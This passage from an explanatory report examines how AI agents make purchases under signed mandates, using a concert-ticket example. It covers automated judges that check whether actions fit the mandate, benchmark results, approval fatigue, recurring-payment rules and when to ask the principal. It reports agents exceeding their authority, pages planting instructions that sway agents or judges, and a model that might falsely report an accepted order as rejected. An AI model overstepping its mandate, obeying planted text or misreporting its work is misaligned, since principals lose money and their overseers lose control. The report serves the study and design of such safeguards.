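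The proposal suits the ticket purchase less well than Alice's suspension. Each object must cover one exact action, but a principal who signs an open mandate doesn't yet know which order the agent will place. The agent's provider would have to attach the object when the agent signs the final order, and by then the principal is absent and couldn't sign to approve the forum. The principal could partly solve this by listing acceptable forums among the limits in the open mandate, but AP2 has no constraint type for that.

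Filing a complaint can also hold an action that hasn't happened yet, or freeze a completed one before it becomes final, if the issuer declares that effect and the system carrying out the action agrees to it in advance. A hold wouldn't help with tickets that the agent buys within seconds. A freeze might stop the payment from reaching the seller while somebody checks the seating plan, but it wouldn't cancel the order.

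Because the hash covers the procedure, the parties could also use the procedure to set the standard of interpretation in advance. It could require the forum to judge the seller on the mandate's literal terms and the agent's provider on what a reasonable agent would have understood. Pinto doesn't suggest this, but it would let the principal know before the concert which of the four standards applied.

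## Automated judgment of whether an action fits the mandate

A court or complaints forum reads the mandate after the purchase, when it may be too late to return the tickets. Checking beforehand whether tickets fit a phrase like "close to the main stage", without asking the principal each time, requires a language model. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, though it has no legal standing.

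### What the judge receives and returns

The most sensible arrangement lets code decide everything it can. For the tickets, code checks the event, the quantity and the price, so it refuses the pair for the wrong night without consulting a model. The judge then receives only the purchases that pass, along with the wording (the layout is invented for illustration):

```
signed text:  "Buy two tickets to this concert when they go on sale,
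              and make sure we're close to the main stage. ..."
code checks:  event, quantity and total all pass
proposed:     order 2 tickets, block D, row 12, $700
history:      principal: "my friend uses a wheelchair"
              agent: searched block A, searched block B
```

The judge returns a reason and one of three verdicts. If the purchase fits, the order goes ahead. If it doesn't fit, the agent receives the reason and looks for other seats. If the answer is unclear, the software holds the order and asks the principal. The judge should be able to stop a purchase the code allowed, but never to allow one the code refused. Otherwise a misleading web page that influenced the judge could get the $1040 pair approved.

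*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a July 2026 audit, supports checking with code before using a model, although it tested whether agents had completed their tasks rather than whether their actions fit a mandate. Code checked the final state, and a model handled only a restricted set of leftover questions. The audit reports that the verdicts matched those of human experts in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, the automated check was stricter than the expert.

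Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a layered check used in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in the current project, and a judge reviews riskier actions such as running commands. The judge first gives a quick yes or no that leans toward blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person to step in, or ends the session if nobody is there.

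This judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might sway the verdict, or the material the agent's tools return, because outsiders can plant instructions in web pages and files. When Anthropic included both, the judge did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users wanted. When Anthropic left out the user's messages, the judge blocked things users had plainly asked for.

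Leaving out tool results would cause a problem for the tickets, because whether row 12 is close depends on the seller's seating plan. The seller could supply the block, row and distance as fixed fields, which leave much less room for planted text than a free-form description.

### Comparing judges with people

The most detailed test is *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents that do penetration testing. These agents attack a client's computer systems with permission and within limits the client sets. Five professional testers labelled 4,897 of the agents' actions as inside or outside those limits, and the majority view counted as the right answer. About 7.7% were outside. The testers were unanimous on 88.1% of actions, and their kappa was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

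Eight models then judged the same actions. Seven of them caught almost no violations when they had only a general policy, without the user's request. With the request, the eight caught between 60% and 94%. GLM-5.2, which also received the agent's earlier actions, caught 87%, but half of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% from the request alone, and about three in five of its flags were false alarms. GLM-5.2 with the earlier actions cost about a third of a cent per action, which is very little for a ticket purchase.

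Caldwell and colleagues also scored each human tester against the other four. On a score that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct, the testers averaged 0.78 and the best automated judge reached 0.66. Judges should therefore be able to improve, but a score of 1 is unrealistic when the expert testers disagree with each other.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tested an automated judge on whole sessions instead of single actions, and found that the judge made most of its errors on sessions where people disagreed. Five people labelled 100 sessions and all agreed on 68, and the judge matched them on 67 of those. Eight of the judge's nine false alarms were on sessions that one or two of the five had also flagged.

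Judging each action as it comes can catch a departure from the user's request earlier than reviewing a whole session. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) examined 148 runs that departed from the user's request, and in over 92% of them the departure began by the second step. The paper's human labellers agreed with a kappa of 0.85.

Everyday tasks give similar results when the limits are explicit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of its judgments agreed with 97. In one disagreement, the user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person considered the extra details unauthorised,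 while the model judge treated them as context.

Each task in that benchmark came with a list of specific actions that would exceed the user's authority, so the judge could check for them. A concertgoer who asks for "close to the main stage" supplies no such list, so 97% is probably too optimistic there.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, kept the action fixed and changed only the permission. For example, a refund might be valid while a delegation is active and invalid after it is withdrawn. Three security specialists labelled the cases and agreed closely (kappa = 0.91), probably because each case came with a written policy. Two of the eight setups judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, a model built to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, presumably because an unauthorised refund looks much like an authorised one.

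Jing and colleagues also found that many actions were blocked without a verdict. When a small model had to report its findings in a structured format, between 117 and 124 of its 160 answers were unusable, and the software blocked the action each time. A log that recorded only "blocked" would make these formatting failures look like cautious judgments. Forcing the output into a valid format made every answer usable, though some were still wrong.

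Results for the Claude Code judge depend heavily on the wording of the request. Anthropic found that the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its own employees' work and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to overwrite shared history.

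*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product in April on 128 requests that deliberately left the extent or risk of the task vague. The product missed 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because its fixed rules let 36.8% of all actions through without consulting the judge. Among the actions the judge reviewed, it blocked 29.7% of those out of scope and 31.9% of those in scope, so it did no better than chance. Anthropic has since strengthened the judge, but a judge would be most useful when the mandate is vaguely worded.

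### Ten thousand actions

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of them are outside the mandate, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds:

```
outside the mandate:    100    flagged:  95% of 100   =  95
inside the mandate:   9,900    flagged:   5% of 9,900 = 495
total flagged:  95 + 495 = 590
share of flags that are real:  95 / 590 = 16%
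```

The judge misses five violations and stops 495 good actions. If half the actions were violations, as in the test by Jing and colleagues, 95% of the actions the same judge flagged would be real violations. A high score on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a principal would face.

The table applies measured rates to the same 10,000 actions. The false-alarm rates for the two setups from Caldwell and colleagues follow from their published figures.

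| Judge | Violations caught | False-alarm rate | Total flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 590 | 16% |
| Anthropic, full check | 83% | 0.4% | 123 | 67% |
| Caldwell and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | 87% | about 7% | about 800 | 11% |
| Caldwell and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | about 12.5% | about 1,330 | 7% |

The judge with the lowest catch rate has by far the most useful flags, because its false-alarm rate is so low. That row combines two datasets, though, and includes only 52 real violations, so the judge's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. When tickets sell out in minutes, a false alarm may keep the principal from getting any, while a missed violation may leave them with poor seats. For a company whose agent can delete customer records, a missed violation could be much worse than a false alarm.

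Running code checks before the judge reduces the number of actions it has to review, but also removes the easy violations, such as a booking for the wrong night. The remaining violations are rarer and harder to detect, so the judge's flags may be right less often than the table suggests.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of how often an agent misbehaves. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of what model judges miss in live transaction agents, argues that a measured miss rate should correct the reported quality. If both error rates are known, the correction is:

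```
true rate = (share flagged - false-alarm rate)
            / (catch rate - false-alarm rate)
          = (5.9% - 5%) / (95% - 5%) = 1%
```

If the false-alarm rate is 5.5%, the same 590 flags imply a true violation rate of only 0.4%. Estimating how often rare violations occur therefore requires an accurate false-alarm rate, and measuring that rate requires people to label a large sample of ordinary actions.

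### How models read ordinary words

Courts have already considered whether a model can determine what ordinary words mean. In one US case, a contractor's insurance policy covered "landscaping", and the parties disputed whether that included installing an in-ground trampoline. Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. He reasoned that models learn from so much text that they can predict how people use words.

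Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea with 138 insurance disputes, 15 models and nine ways of asking whether the policy covered the loss, such as whether the customer "is covered" or whether the model agrees that the customer is not covered. In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the verdict changed with the wording. Some wordings were confusing even for people, but without the four least stable ones, the remaining wordings still all gave the same verdict only a third of the time. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed some verdicts.

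People gave about 30 answers on each insurance dispute. GPT-4, the best model, matched the majority answer 83% of the time, though the researchers had used the human answers to set its cutoff. Answering "covered" every time would have scored 61%. In one case, an artist's bathtub full of paint cracked and damaged her walls, and her policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people agreed. These are older models, and most had little training beyond predicting text, so current ones probably do better.

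Models can also give different answers when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked three models each of 500 legal questions 20 times. The models' answers about who should win varied on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions, with little overlap between models in which questions these were.

A stable answer can also mislead if the text has more than one fair reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the risk that a model settles an open question as though it had one correct answer. If a judge returns "fits" for row 12 every time, the principal never learns that another careful reader might have refused it.

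*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows from the way courts read statutes to measure this. It starts from a set of reasonable interpreters, each with a defensible way of reading a rule, and counts how many reach each verdict. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, then indicates how ambiguous the rule is for that case:

```
P(verdict) = interpreters who reach it / all interpreters
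entropy    = - sum of P(verdict) × log2 P(verdict)
```

If ten interpreters all reject the last row of the hall, the entropy of their verdicts is 0. If they split five to five on row 12, it is 1, the maximum for two possible verdicts. An eight-to-two split gives 0.72. An app could ask the principal about any purchase whose entropy exceeds a chosen threshold, though the entropy depends on who counts as a reasonable interpreter.

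The paper proposes reducing the spread either by restricting how interpreters may read the rule, as courts do with rules of interpretation, or by rewriting the rule. For the tickets, the app could instruct every judge to count only the nearest third of the rows as close, or have the principal name the blocks. Both make "close" more like a term that code can check.

### Getting the same verdict from every verifier

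Yossif's requirement that the same action and mandate get the same verdict everywhere is hard to reconcile with any of this. A mandate could specify the model, its version and the question it is asked. That may not be enough, because when Jing and colleagues ran one small model three times on the same inputs with random sampling switched on, it allowed 57, 41 and 71 of the 80 lawful actions. Fixing the sampling settings would reduce that variation, but the provider may retire the model before a dispute arises. A repeatable verdict can also be wrong, and whoever words the question may in effect decide the verdict.

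Another option is to use several judges. If three judges were each right 95% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. In the example of 10,000 actions, the share of flags that marked real violations would rise from 16% to 58%. If any one of the three could block an action, the false-alarm rate would rise to 14%. Jing and colleagues measured this effect on 1,215 requests governed by formal policies. Adding a second judge to their best one prevented its only wrong approval but also blocked 171 lawful requests that the best judge had allowed.

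Different models give unstable answers on mostly different legal questions, which suggests that a panel of models would reduce some random errors. Like a second model reviewing a draft mandate, a panel wouldn't correct biases that all the models share. Every verifier would also have to use the same panel.

A published threshold, such as acting only when the judge's confidence is at least 0.9, lets outsiders see how a score became a decision, but it doesn't make scores comparable across models. In the insurance test, GPT-4's probabilities ranged from 0 to 1, while one smaller model's never went above 0.6, so that model could not have approved anything at a 0.9 threshold.

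Krausz (2026), in *The verification.* Constraint Family*, combines a threshold with a signature. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft for checking factual claims before an agent acts on them, but the format could carry a judge's verdict on a mandate. Its receipt includes fields like these (simplified):

```
verdict:             supported
confidence:          0.91
adversarial result:  resilient
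recommendation:      confident_supported
gate:                act
mapping:             v0.3.0-2026-05-30, with its hash
```

The mapping is a published document that contains the threshold and the rules for turning the top three fields into a decision. A verifier checks the signature, confirms that the mapping matches its hash, and recomputes the recommendation and the gate. The agent must halt if there is any mismatch, missing field or expired signature. It must also halt if the issuer never tested whether the verdict holds up under deliberate pressure, even at a confidence of 0.91. Publishers can't change a mapping after issuing it, so an arbitrator can still apply the old rules after a new version appears.

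This gives every verifier the same decision from the same receipt, but the verifier recomputes only the last step. The verdict and the confidence still come from the issuer's model, so a different issuer could sign "refuted" for the same seats and its receipt would be just as valid.

Krausz tries to make inflated confidence detectable by requiring issuers to publish the dataset and method they used for calibration. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 91% of the verdicts it gives with 0.91 confidence are right. The draft's reference software scores 57.6% on a public dataset of real-world claims. That score alone doesn't show whether the software's high-confidence verdicts are reliable, and testing on factual claims wouldn't show much about how a judge interprets the word "close".

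The conflict is easier to manage if the principal's provider runs the judge before the agent places an order, and sellers and payment firms don't run it. They can check the typed terms in code and reach the same verdict. But the provider may gain from the purchase, so an outsider needs some evidence that it ran the judge and respected the result. A signed receipt is a good way to provide that evidence.

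### Sending unclear cases to a person

People are poor at spotting a bad action in a long series of routine ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed an agent's commands during a coding task. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but these factors alone don't convincingly explain such a large gap.

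The kind of question also matters. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, because a plan gives them something to disagree with. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking helped, and the simulated user always answered consistently, which real people don't.

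If the software sent all 590 flags from the earlier example to the principal, about five in every six would be false alarms, and the principal would soon start approving them without reading them. Sending only the unclear cases would be better, but this relies on the judge to identify them. Caldwell and colleagues tested only whether actions were in or out of scope and left the question of when to involve a person to future work.

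For the tickets, no judge can settle whether a seat is close enough, but the principal can. Asking "The closest pair under $1000 is in row 12 of 15. Is that close enough?" gives the principal the fact that makes the case unclear, and their answer decides what "close" meant. Asking only "Allow this purchase?" invites a reflexive yes.

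## One-off and standing mandates, and when to ask again

A principal who agrees that row 12 is close enough has approved one purchase, so the concert mandate should end once the agent has bought the tickets. A mandate for a monthly expense has to keep working, perhaps for a year after the principal last thought about it.

### Using up a one-off mandate

An open mandate is a signed file, and using it leaves the file unchanged. Something else therefore has to record that the agent has used it, and in AP2 a signed receipt does this:

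1. The agent's software signs closed mandates for one order, such as the $700 pair. Each contains a hash that ties it to the open mandate.
2. Whoever accepts or rejects a closed mandate returns a signed receipt with the result and that mandate's hash.
3. After a success, the software stores the receipt with both mandates and narrows the open mandate, often so far that the agent can't use it again. After a rejection, the agent may try another order.

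Under AP2's rules, an agent that has presented an open mandate must not present it again until it receives a rejection. This stops it from ordering one pair of tickets from the box office and another from a resale site.

A model misled by a malicious web page might ignore that rule, so ordinary code has to apply it. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests letting code check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. The code must also protect the receipts from the model, which could otherwise report an order as rejected when the seller had accepted it.

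All of this depends on the agent's provider. If its code wrongly signs two orders, each seller sees a valid mandate and doesn't know about the other order. The credential provider may see both, because it issues a payment token for each. AP2 allows the credential provider to reject overlapping mandates or cancel a token it has already issued, but doesn't require either. Requiring it to check for overlapping mandates would protect the principal better.

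A lost receipt causes the opposite problem. If the box office accepts the order but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation, the agent may assume the order failed and buy a second pair of tickets. If it waits, as the rule requires, and the order did fail, it may miss the sale. Missing the sale is usually less harmful than buying twice, and the agent can ask the seller for the order's status while it waits.

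### Twelve uses and $1000

Suppose hall 17 also runs a monthly jazz night and sells every pair of tickets under one product code. The principal wants to go every month next year. The payment side of a standing mandate could use the recurrence and budget values from AP2's own examples (the layout is simplified):

```
payment.amount_range:      max 10000, USD
payment.agent_recurrence:  MONTHLY, max_occurrences 12
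payment.budget:            max 1000.00, USD
```

The budget is a total for the life of the mandate and doesn't restart each month. The amount range is still needed because without it the agent could spend the whole $1000 in January.

A pair costs $80 until the hall raises the price to $90 in July.

| Use | Price | Total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, January to June | $80 each | $480 after June | Pays |
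| 7 to 11, July to November | $90 each | $930 after November | Pays |
| 12, December | $90 | $1020 | Refuses, over budget |

A December payment would be within the permitted number of uses and the limit for each payment, but the principal misses the last concert because of a price rise five months earlier.

The verifier can refuse only if it has a record of the other eleven payments. AP2 requires someone to track earlier uses and add each approved amount to a running total, and it makes the credential provider and any card network check the constraints. If the mandate allows cards from two providers, neither provider sees all the spending. UK banks avoid this with variable recurring payments because each consent draws on one account. A later adjudicator also needs the payment history, because the December mandate alone can't show whether the refusal was right.

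The counting rules are also ambiguous. AP2 allows a payment if the maximum number of uses is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". If the maximum is 12 and the count leaves out the payment under review, a thirteenth payment passes. "Monthly" is also unclear, because jazz nights on 29 January and 26 February are 28 days apart. A verifier that counts calendar months accepts the second payment, while one that requires 30 days between payments refuses it.

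Read literally, AP2's ban on presenting a mandate again without a rejection conflicts with recurring payments, because January's payment succeeds and produces no rejection. Elsewhere AP2 bans only "overlapping" closed mandates, which is probably the intended meaning.

### Raising a limit

In November the principal might notice the shortfall and raise the budget. If they do this in the obvious way, by cancelling the mandate and signing a new one, a counter tied to the old mandate starts again from zero.

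Dakota's *Amend a mandate*, documentation from a payments platform for businesses, describes this fault in its own earlier design. In its example, an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit when the customer raises the limit to 20,000:

```
replace the mandate:  20,000 - 0     = 20,000 left   (29,000 possible this month)
amend the mandate:    20,000 - 9,000 = 11,000 left   (20,000 possible this month)
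```

The customer who asked for a limit of 20,000 meant the second line. Dakota now adds a new version to the existing mandate and keeps one spending record for the whole mandate. Old versions stay readable. The signature on an amendment covers the new rule and the version number, so nobody can reuse the approval of version 2 to create version 3.

Adding a payee can raise the total an agent can spend, even if no payee's limit changes. If a mandate allows 2,000 for each of three suppliers, the agent can spend 6,000. If it pays the first supplier the full 2,000 and the customer then replaces that supplier with a fourth, the new supplier has its own 2,000 limit, so the possible total rises to 8,000. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the mandate has an overall cap, but it always allows the customer to remove one.

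Lowering a monthly limit can also stop all payments unexpectedly. If a customer has already spent 9,000 in a month and cuts the limit to 5,000, the agent can't pay anyone until the next month. Dakota advises developers to tell users this, because "reduce my limit" and "stop all payments this month" feel like different actions.

AP2's budget rule counts spending under one payment mandate, so the count for a replacement mandate would also start from zero. The old mandate might remain usable until it expired, unless the principal's software withdrew it.

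### When the mandate outlives the wish

The jazz mandate can stop matching what the principal wants in several ways. A price rise is the easiest to catch because the limits are numeric. The friend who comes along might move away at the end of July, which would change nothing in the mandate. The hall might also replace the jazz with karaoke under the same product code.

Suppose the friend does move, and the principal wouldn't go alone but forgets about the mandate. The defences differ in what they cost and what they save:

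| Defence | Further requests or notices in the year | Unwanted tickets |
|---|---|---|
| One signature for 12 months | None | August to November, $360 |
| Renewal every three months | 3 | August and September, $180 |
| Notice before each purchase | 11 | None, if the principal reads August's notice |
| Expiry after one month | 11 | None |

The last two, notice and expiry, interrupt the principal equally often, but the agent buys the tickets if the principal ignores a notice and doesn't if the principal ignores a request to sign again. Notice therefore suits things people would be sorry to lose, such as insurance, and expiry suits things they can easily do without.

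For one-off tasks, AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, and its sample payment mandate lasts an hour. If the big concert goes on sale at 9:00 on 7 December, a mandate signed two days earlier could expire at noon on the 7th. An agent that has found nothing by then would have to ask the principal again.

### Notice before each debit in India

India combines several of these defences. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), a framework that took effect on 21 April, covers recurring payments by card, prepaid account and UPI, the country's instant payment network. Setting up an e-mandate and making the first payment each require an additional factor of authentication, such as a one-time code. Every e-mandate must have a validity period, which the customer can change, and the customer can withdraw the mandate at any time. If the amounts vary, the customer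 can set a maximum for each payment.

At least 24 hours before each debit, the issuer, usually the customer's bank, must send a notice with the merchant's name, the amount, the time, the mandate's reference number and the reason for the debit. The customer can then refuse that payment or cancel the whole mandate. Refusing requires authenticating again, but the payment goes ahead if the customer does nothing. The customer gets a second notice after the payment.

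Payments above ₹15,000 (roughly $160) need additional authentication each time. The threshold is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. The pair of jazz tickets would go through after a notice, but the $700 concert tickets would need the principal's approval.

The framework's threshold applies to each payment, not to a monthly total, so two payments of ₹10,000 need no extra authentication. Payments under an e-mandate are also exempt from any other limits the customer has set, so a general spending cap won't stop payments under a badly drafted mandate.

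A day's notice is also too slow for an agent buying tickets that sell out in minutes. The Reserve Bank waives the notice for automatic top-ups of toll tags and transit cards, presumably because a driver at a toll booth can't wait a day.

Reuters' *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026) reported on 1 September that the operator of India's UPI payment network was preparing a protocol that would let agents make small payments without separate approval. The protocol would build partly on Reserve Pay, which lets a customer block funds in advance for several debits, according to Apetrei's *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (2026). Banks currently limit a block to about $105 for up to 90 days. Because each debit comes out of the blocked funds, no separate party has to keep a running total.

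Ten days later the project was on hold while the operator worked on user protection and on the risks and liabilities of agents going rogue, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026).

### Four reasons to go back to the principal

Asking only when something about a purchase calls for it takes less of the principal's time than a notice before every payment. Four situations justify it:

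| Reason to ask | Ticket example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches an escalating limit | $1040, if the $1000 limit is escalating | Code that compares the two numbers |
| A verifier can't evaluate a term | A limit on row numbers that the box office's software doesn't recognise | The verifier's code |
| The next step is irreversible | Tickets with no refund or resale | Code, if the seller publishes its refund terms as a field |
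| The instruction has more than one fair reading | Row 12 of 15 | A language model, with some errors |

AP2's `unresolved_constraint` error, which brings the principal back to approve an order, covers the second case. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, either the seller or the credential provider can send it. A price above the limit produces `invalid_mandate`, which is final, so a principal who wants to be asked about higher prices needs software outside AP2.

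### When a question is worth its cost

Even a good reason to ask may not justify an interruption. Yossif warns that a badly placed boundary can fail in either direction, but doesn't propose a way to place it. A simple rule from decision theory is to ask when the expected loss from acting wrongly exceeds the cost of interrupting:

```
ask if  p × L  >  c + d

p = chance that the principal would object to the purchase
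L = what the principal loses if the agent makes it anyway
c = cost of the principal's time and attention
d = expected loss from the delay
```

Suppose the agent has found the $700 pair in row 12. There is a 30% chance that the principal would think row 12 is too far back, in which case they could resell the tickets for $500. The expected loss from buying without asking is 30% of $200, or $60. A minute of the principal's attention costs $2.

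Delay matters only if the principal would have wanted the seats, which is 70% likely. Suppose the seats are worth $200 more to them than the price in that case. If there is a 10% chance that someone else buys the seats during the wait, the expected loss from delay is 0.1 × 0.7 × $200 = $14.

| Situation | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 12, no risk of losing the seats | $60 | $2 | Ask |
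| Row 12, 10% risk | $60 | $16 | Ask |
| Row 12, 50% risk | $60 | $72 | Buy |
| Jazz night in February, 2% chance the principal has lost interest, no resale | $1.60 | $2 | Buy |
| Jazz night in October, 10% chance, no resale | $9 | $2 | Ask |

The last two rows show why a standing mandate needs renewal. The price has barely changed, but the principal has had eight more months to change their mind.

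The calculation assumes that the principal considers the question properly. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the principal were equally inattentive, asking about row 12 would prevent about $8 of the $60 expected loss. With a 10% risk of losing the seats, the question would cost $16, more than the loss it would prevent, and would no longer be worth asking.

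The rule applies only to actions the mandate allows. If the $1000 limit is a hard constraint, an agent can't buy the $1040 pair, even if it calculates that the principal probably wouldn't mind.

Letting the agent estimate p during the task is also risky, because the agent may be wrong and a provider that earns commission gains from a low estimate. The principal can instead use the rule in advance to choose a threshold and sign it as an escalating constraint. If one purchase in a hundred from a known seller turns out to be unwanted and worthless, and a question costs $2, the agent should ask about purchases above $200. The same reasoning supports India's higher threshold for insurance and card bills, since customers presumably object to fewer of those payments.

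An agent can ask questions most easily at signing, when the principal is present and other buyers aren't buying the seats while it waits for an answer. This adds to the legal reasons for asking early what the principal means by a word like "close".

### Asking too often and too rarely

The best figures on repeated approval come from coding agents. The approval rate among Claude Code users is 97%, up from an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Most of the approved actions were probably harmless, so a high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

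The settings people choose are clearer evidence that they tire of the questions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can do almost anything, so they amounted to approving every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Asking too many questions can therefore lead the principal to switch off the important ones as well.

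People also delegate more with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to an Anthropic study. The share passes 40% among experienced users, according to a summary of the study in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Some of the rise may be because people who distrusted the tool stopped using it.

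Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to CFA UK's summary. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when something looks wrong. A principal who has signed a standing mandate isn't watching, so they can't oversee the agent this way unless it sends notices.

On the most complex tasks in the same study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to CFA UK's summary. That count doesn't show whether Claude Code asked the right questions, since an agent could stop often and still guess about the one thing the user left out.

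A direct test would give an agent the same task twice, once with a gap in the instruction and once without. For the tickets, one version would ask for seats "close to the main stage" and the other for seats in block A or B. A good agent would ask about seating in the first and buy without asking in the second. An agent that asks both times would score perfectly on a test with only vague instructions, but its users would soon turn the questions off.
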